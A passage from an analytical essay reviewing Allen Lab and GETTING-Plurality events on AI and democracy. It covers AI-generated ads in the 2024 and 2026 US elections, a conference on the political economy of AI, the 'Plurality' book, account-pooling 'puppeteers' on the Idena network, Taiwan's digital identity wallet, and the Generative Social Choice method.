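Near the end of the year, the Allen Lab brought back Allen and Persily, with Bruce Schneier in place of Pentland. They agreed that most of the fears had not come true. Persily observed that the AI images that spread widely were largely satirical and built on stories already in circulation. Several politicians had dismissed real but unflattering events as AI-generated, the loss of trust he had warned about. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sent users with political questions to sources such as the Associated Press.

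The panelists were judging their own predictions, but outside data on paid advertising supports their assessment. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 US campaigns. But the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT is Protecting Elections in the Age of AI* (2025) announced a study of the 2024 campaigns that warned against relaxing too soon.

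The 2026 midterms bore out that warning, at least on quantity. The May and September counts below come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from the group's next report, as covered in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

| Count in 2026 | Ads identified | Spending | From the Republican side | Without an AI disclaimer |
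|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 69% of ads |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads | 73% of ads |

After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that total spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

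These sums cover any ad made even partly with AI, including one with a generated handshake instead of stock footage, so they do not measure spending on deepfakes. They also exclude ads in which nobody noticed the AI. The disclosure figures probably overstate how often campaigns disclosed their use of AI, because the researchers found some ads by searching for AI disclaimers and were more likely to miss ads without them. In September, undisclosed ads accounted for 78% of the spending, more than their share of the number of ads. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and only 30 states require one.

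The Texas Senate race shows how little some state laws achieve. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad run by the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact reported that by 22 June, AI ads from a group called Citizens for Sanity had already gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

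After Talarico won, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed to sway voters. His win is weak evidence for this, since he might have won by more without the ads, and Republicans lost races at many levels that year for many possible reasons. The ads may have hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence of a backlash, and in a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to show an opponent saying something they never said. But people who disapprove of an ad can still absorb its message.

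Of the three speakers, Persily best described 2026, when ordinary campaigns and party groups used AI to make the kind of attack ads they had always made. But his rule is hard to refute because almost any outcome would fit it, and it didn't indicate that one side would adopt AI so much faster than the other. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), published on Schneier on Security a year before the vote by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, predicted that one political side would make most use of AI and that Republicans were better placed to do so.

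Pentland's remedy would not have affected the Paxton ad, whose sponsor was a real person and a known candidate. Allen's fear that fact-checkers would be overwhelmed is harder to judge, because journalists could examine a few hundred paid ads, but the Wesleyan count excludes what ordinary users post for free. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters might stop believing anything. Persily shared this concern, but by 2026 the fakes were common enough that "panic" no longer seems a fair word for it.

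### The conference of 8 May 2024

Panelists at the second elections webinar named the concentration of power in a few AI companies as a subject for more research. The May conference, which GETTING-Plurality convened and the Allen Lab hosted, had already addressed this subject. Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI* describes a day of talks on why companies develop AI as they do and what governments and the public could do differently.

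The opening talks covered the data, labor and natural resources used to build AI models. Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School argued that the way companies extract data favors monopolists and deepens the imbalance of power between workers and managers. His colleague Sharon Block described the people who label training data, often abroad and for contractors that escape regulation. She argued that the systems companies call "artificial" and "innovative" depend on very old forms of exploitation. Noman Bashir of MIT spoke about carbon emissions and water use, which he said were still difficult to measure.

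A panel on incentives followed, with Amba Kak of AI Now, Janet Haven of Data & Society and Julius Krein of the journal *American Affairs*. They disagreed about industrial policy and about breaking up or restraining large technology companies, but the Ash Center did not record who held which view. The two policies can easily conflict, because a government that wants a strong national AI industry may support the same companies that its competition authorities want to limit.

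The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy called for democratic control of the "means of prediction", by which he meant the data, energy and labor behind AI. Three historians, Marc Aidinoff, Andy Russell and Susannah Glickman, then discussed how earlier technologies developed. Russell argued that the industry's dependence on enormous starting capital, often from venture funds, is new. Glickman noted that the state often sets the direction of innovation without announcing it. Their history shows that the industry's present arrangement is not inevitable, but not whether an older one could pay for AI models as expensive as today's.

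Two Massachusetts officials on the panel on AI in the public interest, technology secretary Jason Snyder and economic development secretary Yvonne Hao, thought that cautious use of AI could improve local services. Another panelist, Ami Fields-Meyer, a former chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned about misuse and unintended consequences when governments adopt AI.

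In the final session, Sanders presented his work with Schneier on "public AI", which public bodies would offer as an alternative to commercial products. Rebecca Henderson of Harvard Business School wanted people to rediscover the pleasures of life away from screens, and Glen Weyl spoke about the book he wrote with Audrey Tang. Weyl, who worked at Microsoft, was the only listed speaker from a large technology company.

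### Three of the conference essays

Several participants later wrote essays, which Pascal introduced and summarized in *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*. Ajeet Singh's essay is about Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover older Americans. An insurer generally receives a set amount for each member, and more for members with more recorded illnesses, so it earns more if it records more diagnoses or pays for less treatment. Singh argues that for-profit companies have used AI to take more from patients and the government, and that this has often made care worse. The example is well chosen because people frequently name medicine as the field in which AI will do the most good.

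David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks argue that hype from companies, investors and the media persuaded the public that generative AI was inevitable, which led organizations to adopt it quickly. Once an organization has rebuilt its work around a technology, turning back is difficult, an effect known as path dependence. Harm to workers, the environment and public information can therefore outlast the hype. Widder and Hicks wrongly expected the bubble to deflate. Among US political consultants, for example, the share using AI at least weekly rose from 59% to 83% in one year, according to the survey Greenwood cites. Their argument about path dependence still holds, since wider adoption makes it harder to turn back.

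Sarah Hubbard, who co-wrote the "Roadmap", proposed cooperatives owned by and accountable to their members for several layers of the technology, including cloud computing and data. She also proposed collective governance of AI systems. A data cooperative seems the most practical of these, because its members already have data that developers want and could bargain together over its use. A cooperative that trained its own leading model would need vast sums, which it could hardly raise from its members alone.

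### Is concentration the problem?

The conference and the essays mostly blame concentrated private development, but Singh's own case suggests that the cause is how Medicare pays insurers. The insurers he criticizes would have the same reasons to misuse AI if they could buy it from a hundred small developers, so changing how Medicare pays them might do more good than breaking up an AI company.

The midterm ads support the same conclusion. They came from campaigns across the country that had access to cheap, convenient tools, and dispersing the technology further would not have stopped them. A few large developers may also be easier to supervise. Allen and colleagues noted in the "Roadmap" that open-source models let users avoid the safeguards and accountability that a company can provide, and their plan to license laboratories is easier to enforce if there are few laboratories. They also accepted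 that a dynamic market economy is essential. Public ownership has its own dangers, as Fields-Meyer's warning about government use implies.

This argument works against the view that concentration explains every harm from AI, but it is weaker on political influence, because supervision depends on rules that wealthy companies can help to write. WYSU (2026) reported that groups tied to the AI industry were trying to shape future regulation through the midterms, and that AI-focused political action committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-2026. That total may include money from groups that want stricter rules, so it does not show how much the industry spent to prevent them. In the spring, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) accused President Trump of siding with industry lobbyists against state regulation, although more than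 70% of likely voters in a 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

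## Workshops on online identity and collective choice, and the 2024 panel with Audrey Tang

Danielle Allen's session on the "Roadmap" was part of a series of paper workshops that the Allen Lab held on Zoom. Each 75-minute workshop covered one paper about governing new technology or using it for democracy. The organizers sent out the paper in advance and expected everyone to read it. The author gave a short presentation, a commentator responded, and then the whole group discussed the paper.

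Three workshops dealt with who should count as a participant in an online democracy and how to combine what participants want. Only Puja Ohlhaver's has a firm date, 13 June 2024. The Ash Center listed the times of Glen Weyl's and Ariel Procaccia's sessions in Eastern Daylight Time but gave no dates, so each took place between March and early November, probably in 2023 or 2024. Weyl's was probably the earliest, because the announcement described his book as still in progress.

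### The book "Plurality"

Weyl was writing *Plurality* with Audrey Tang and many other contributors, who worked in the open using Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. The workshop covered three chapters, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality*. Sandy Pentland, the commentator, wanted people online to be anonymous but verified as human.

Vitalik Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, summarized the book's political argument as a choice among three programs. Under "Technocracy", a small elite uses AI to create wealth and distributes it to everyone else. "Libertarianism" relies on property rights, entrepreneurs and the freedom to leave. Weyl and Tang think technocracy risks authoritarian rule, libertarianism risks conflict, and present-day democracy risks stagnation. Their alternative is a democracy that uses digital tools to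 gather much more information from citizens than an occasional vote can convey, and that strengthens the groups between the individual and the state.

The book takes its view of people from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that individuality comes from belonging to a unique combination of groups. Weyl and Tang therefore want institutions to take account of both people and the connections between them. When people vote independently, their votes partly cancel out, so 10,000 of them have about as much combined influence as 100 people who all vote the same way. To correct for this, the book proposes counting *N* closely correlated votes as only √*N*.

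Somebody then has to determine whose votes are correlated, which coordinated groups have reason to hide. Buterin proposes inferring it from the votes themselves. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote "yes" on an issue, while David and Eve vote "no". A simple count gives "yes" a 3–2 win. Buterin would instead give each pair of voters one vote, divided only among the issues on which they agree. David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their whole vote goes to "no". The other three agree on almost everything, so their pairs' votes are spread across many issues and give "yes" a total of only 11/12. "No" therefore wins by 1 to 11/12.

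Buterin was a sympathetic reviewer but not a neutral one, since he had contributed an example to the book and had written "Decentralized Society" with Weyl and Ohlhaver. He called the book an attempt to reinvent liberalism and thought social media, blockchain communities and local government were the best places to try its ideas. But he complained that a general "vibe" held together claims that people might accept or reject for different reasons. For example, someone can think voting systems should discount correlated votes and still believe that great works come from a single author. He also thought the book's goals, including a 10% rise in economic output and two more decades of life, were too modest, and he noted that the book has no real notion of better and worse ideas.

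The voting rule has another drawback. Members of a union or a small religious community may vote alike because they share an interest and have talked it over. The rule would give their votes less weight because they had reached agreement, even though, according to Farrell and Han, such lasting groups make democratic bargains possible.

### Idena and its "puppeteers"

Weyl and Tang also criticize identity systems that depend on a single test. Scanning people's eyes only when they open an account protects their privacy afterward but lets them sell the account. Ohlhaver's workshop was about a network where something similar happened. According to the Ash Center, the commentator was Judith Donath, who had helped organize Schneier's 2022 workshop.

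Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an online account belongs to a real, unique human. It is meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party gains extra votes or rewards by running many accounts as if they were different people. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) set a more demanding standard, requiring that the method also leave people free from coercion and bribery.

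*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed two arrangements of the same pictures, and users had to pick the one that told a sensible story. Since nobody can take many tests at once, a person could keep two or three accounts at most. To discourage people from selling accounts, the rules also locked up 20% of an account's earnings. A dishonest seller could still withdraw those earnings after the sale, which would destroy the account's verified status.

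The puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022, when the study period ended. That was before ChatGPT, and such puzzles would be unlikely to stop current models. But the network failed because some operators recruited people to keep passing the tests, paid them in local currency, and held the secret keys that controlled their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators "puppeteers". In December 2020, one in Russia admitted to paying more than 500 participants.

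The arrangement was profitable because of differences in wages. The median reward was $14 per round, or $56 an hour if a round took 15 minutes, while median hourly income was about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. (Elsewhere the paper puts the work at 30 minutes, which would halve the hourly figure.)

In March 2021 the Idena community decided to bring these pools into the open by letting accounts delegate to an operator. This also made large pools cheaper to run. Suppose an operator has *a* accounts, each earning *c* from the tests and *m* from helping to run the blockchain, and each costing *t* in participants' time. Running a node, the software that keeps the blockchain going, costs *n*. The operator's profit changed as follows:

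Before delegation: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

After delegation: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

An operator with 100 accounts thus paid for one node instead of 100. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. By then, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

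Under Idena's rules, each node had one vote, so accounts that joined a pool gave up their own. In May 2022, large pools held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes, while independent accounts had about 89% of votes. The puppeteers had not taken over Idena's formal voting, although they could have regained the votes after three rounds by withdrawing accounts from their pools. Voting was still unequal, because most verified people no longer had a vote of their own.

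Control of other people's accounts can decide an election in which each account has one vote. Suppose ten verified people vote on whether to hire a contractor, and two favor it and eight oppose it. The contractor pays four opponents $2 each for control of their accounts and votes yes with all four, so yes wins 6–4. A search for bots would find none, because each account still belongs to a real person. The square-root rule would count the four accounts as two votes and produce a tie, but only if the organizers knew that one person controlled them.

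Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out bots is not enough, because people can follow instructions as mechanically as bots do. They would base identity on a person's many social ties instead of one global test. Their evidence for concentration is stronger than their evidence for exploitation. All 31 of the largest pools, which the 23 entities ran, showed signs that an operator held participants' keys, such as many accounts making transfers at the same moment. But some operators said they were providing a service, and informed customers might hand over their keys to avoid the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues reject this explanation for the large pools mainly because they found little advertising and few complaints, but customers and operators could have dealt with each other in private.

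Two of the authors held Idena's tokens, and one of them, Mikhail Nikulin, was a founder. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, though it helped justify the redesign that followed.

### Taiwan's digital identity wallet

Idena paid anonymous people around the world to prove that they were human, and participants had little legal protection. As Taiwan's experience shows, a government can issue credentials to people it already knows and prosecute anyone who buys votes.

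In 2019 Taiwan announced a compulsory identity card with a chip. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights went to court in November 2020, arguing that the cards would leave records of people's activities, according to *Taiwan’s Digital Wallet*. The government suspended the project in January 2021, and the court later recognized the danger of these records, according to Biometric Update's *Lawyers hail court ruling that Taiwan’s digital ID scheme needs special laws*.

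The government's next attempt was a voluntary phone wallet, formally launched in December 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *What is the Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet (TW DIW)?* describes it as a carrier for credentials such as driver's licenses and student cards, not a digital ID card. Its main protection is selective disclosure. For example, a customer collecting a parcel at a convenience store can let the clerk scan a code to confirm the delivery, instead of showing a paper card and revealing everything printed on it (Taipei Times, 2025).

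The wallet uses verifiable credentials, which an issuer gives directly to the holder. A shop or agency can check a credential without consulting a central database that records every use, as the Ethereum Foundation explains. Developers often add zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can show, for instance, that someone is an adult without revealing their date of birth.

The Allen Lab later published a case study by Yen-Lin Huang, one of its policy fellows, about Taiwan's work on digital identity. Huang led the ministry's development of decentralized identity systems from 2023 to 2025, according to the Ash Center's *Yen-Lin Huang*.

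The wallet addresses the objection about surveillance better than the problem Idena had. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *What Is the Taiwan Digital Identity Wallet?* lists biometric authentication among its features, which should help against thieves but cannot stop a holder from unlocking the phone and following a paymaster's instructions. Handing over a wallet that contains a driver's license is riskier than handing over an Idena account, so fewer people would probably do it for $2. If they did, it would be harder to detect. Ohlhaver and colleagues found the puppeteers by studying public transaction records, which a system designed for privacy is meant to avoid leaving.

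More recent cryptography has not solved this problem. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on credentials from trusted authorities to show that someone is unique. These credentials can show that a person exists, but not whether that person is acting freely.

### "Generative Social Choice"

Even if every participant is genuine and independent, organizers still have to combine their opinions. Ordinary voting requires a fixed list of options, and Polis, which Anthropic used for its public constitution, can select only from statements that people have submitted. Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist, presented a method that generates new statements. Divya Siddarth commented and Zoë Hitzig moderated, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — “Generative Social Choice”*.

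Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model for two tasks. It predicts how a participant would rate a statement, based on what that person has written, and it drafts statements that a group would like. A voting rule controls the process. To choose *k* statements for *n* participants, it works as follows:

1. Find the statement that does best with some group of *n*/*k* participants, judging it by the lowest rating that anyone in the group would give.
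2. Add the statement to the list and assign it to the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat with the rest until there are *k* statements.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A view shared by 40 people can therefore get two of the five statements, but a group of ten with an unusual view is not entitled to one.

The resulting guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Whenever a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some possible statement at θ or higher, the rule assigns at least one of them a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher. This holds because the whole group is still available when its first member is assigned a statement, so the rule could choose the one they all rate at θ or higher. The rule always chooses the statement with the highest possible minimum rating, so the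 first member must rate the assigned statement at θ or higher.

This guarantee is modest. If 20 people would all rate some statement 6 out of 6, the guarantee is met when one of them receives a statement they would rate 6, however low the other 19 would rate theirs. It also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. It treats each statement as a complete viewpoint, so it would need changes for a negotiation in which people trade one demand for another.

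Scale is also a difficulty, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample of participants is enough if opinions have some structure, and that the sample size does not depend on the size of the population. In their example, opinions vary along three dimensions, such as religious versus secular. For five statements and a failure rate below one in a million, their formula gives about 12,000 people multiplied by an unspecified constant. Unless the constant is very small, the opinions of that many people would far exceed the 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model in their experiments could read at once. The method could in principle work for a whole nation, but a workable system would have to use smaller samples without the full guarantee.

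In the pilot, which concerned abortion policy, 100 US residents described their views in writing and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their opinion. To test the predictions, the researchers hid one rating at a time and asked GPT-4o to guess it. Its guesses were off by 0.93 points on average, and it put pairs of different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a conventional clustering program for that task and had the model draft statements for each group.

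They then showed the five resulting statements to a new sample of 100 US residents and matched each statement to 20 people. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is a good result for such a divisive subject, and it shows that five statements can describe the range of opinion. But because these ratings were of each person's own statement, not the whole list, they are not evidence that 84% of people could accept the same abortion law.

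These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. Procaccia may have presented an earlier version, which used an older form of GPT-4 that could process less text. *Generative Social Choice* (2024) appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Economics and Computation. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) then introduced another algorithm with its own guarantees and a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

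Other researchers have moved toward a single statement for everyone. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats each token as a small public decision and aims for fairness at every step, whereas Fish and colleagues mostly apply their rule to finished statements. A single statement is more useful to a government that has to act, though a list of five reflects disagreement more accurately. Somebody still has to choose among the five, and alignment assemblies leave the same decision to their organizers.

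### The panel with Tang and Megan Smith

In autumn 2024 Tang, who had left the Taiwanese government by then, spoke at Harvard with Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer, and two Harvard professors, Allen and Mathias Risse. The Allen Lab, the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies hosted the event in the John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum, according to the Ash Center's *Building a Digital Democracy with Audrey Tang and Megan Smith*. GETTING-Plurality was not among the named hosts, although Allen led both the network and the Lab.

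The panelists discussed how governments can use ideas from outsiders. Tang and Smith both praised hackathons, short events at which volunteers and officials build something together. For Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, the state promised to consider the winning idea for investment in digital infrastructure. They also thought officials needed "air cover", or protection from superiors when an experiment fails. Smith encouraged people to alternate between working at technology companies and in government.

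Tang described trust as working "with the people" instead of for them, and the panel discussed tools that let citizens audit their government. Buterin's essay quotes Tang on an earlier example, in which Taiwanese programmers built alternative versions of government websites that visitors could reach by changing the "o" in the address to a zero. When some of these became popular, ministries adopted the code for their official sites. Officials could judge a working website rather than a list of recommendations like those a citizens' assembly produces. This approach works best for services that volunteers can build, and is less suited to questions such as who should pay for them.

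### Later workshops

Weyl returned to the series with Luke Thorburn and Emillie de Keulenaar (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Prosocial Media with Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, and Emillie de Keulenaar*). Their paper, *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included Siddarth and Tang, extended the ideas of "Plurality" to social media. It argued that platforms hide from users which communities see and accept a post, so a user can easily mistake the opinion of a narrow group for general agreement.

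Weyl and colleagues proposed labeling each post with the communities that broadly accept it or disagree about it, which would restore some of the context that "Plural Publics" had warned could be lost. Platforms would promote posts that appeal across a community's internal divisions and give each side a fair share of attention. Communities and individuals could pay to give more weight to content they valued. This would make platforms less dependent on advertisers, but it could also favor rich communities over poor ones, so they suggested subsidies for groups that platforms serve badly.

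Two other workshops, for which the Ash Center gave no year, were about regulating companies rather than designing tools. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, presented a chapter on Facebook's encounters with Congress, and Allison Stanger commented on it. Jasanoff argued that legislators were unwilling to restrain the main source of US economic growth, so even worries about privacy, misinformation and children's health had not led to stricter rules, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop*.

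Lilian Coral of New America thought the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons had encouraged countries to hoard the technology. According to the Ash Center, Coral proposed a better model in the Human Genome Project, a 13-year international effort to map human DNA that began in 1990. The comparison is useful for government-funded research, but the genome project had public funding and a fixed goal, while private companies develop most advanced AI and have no agreed stopping point.
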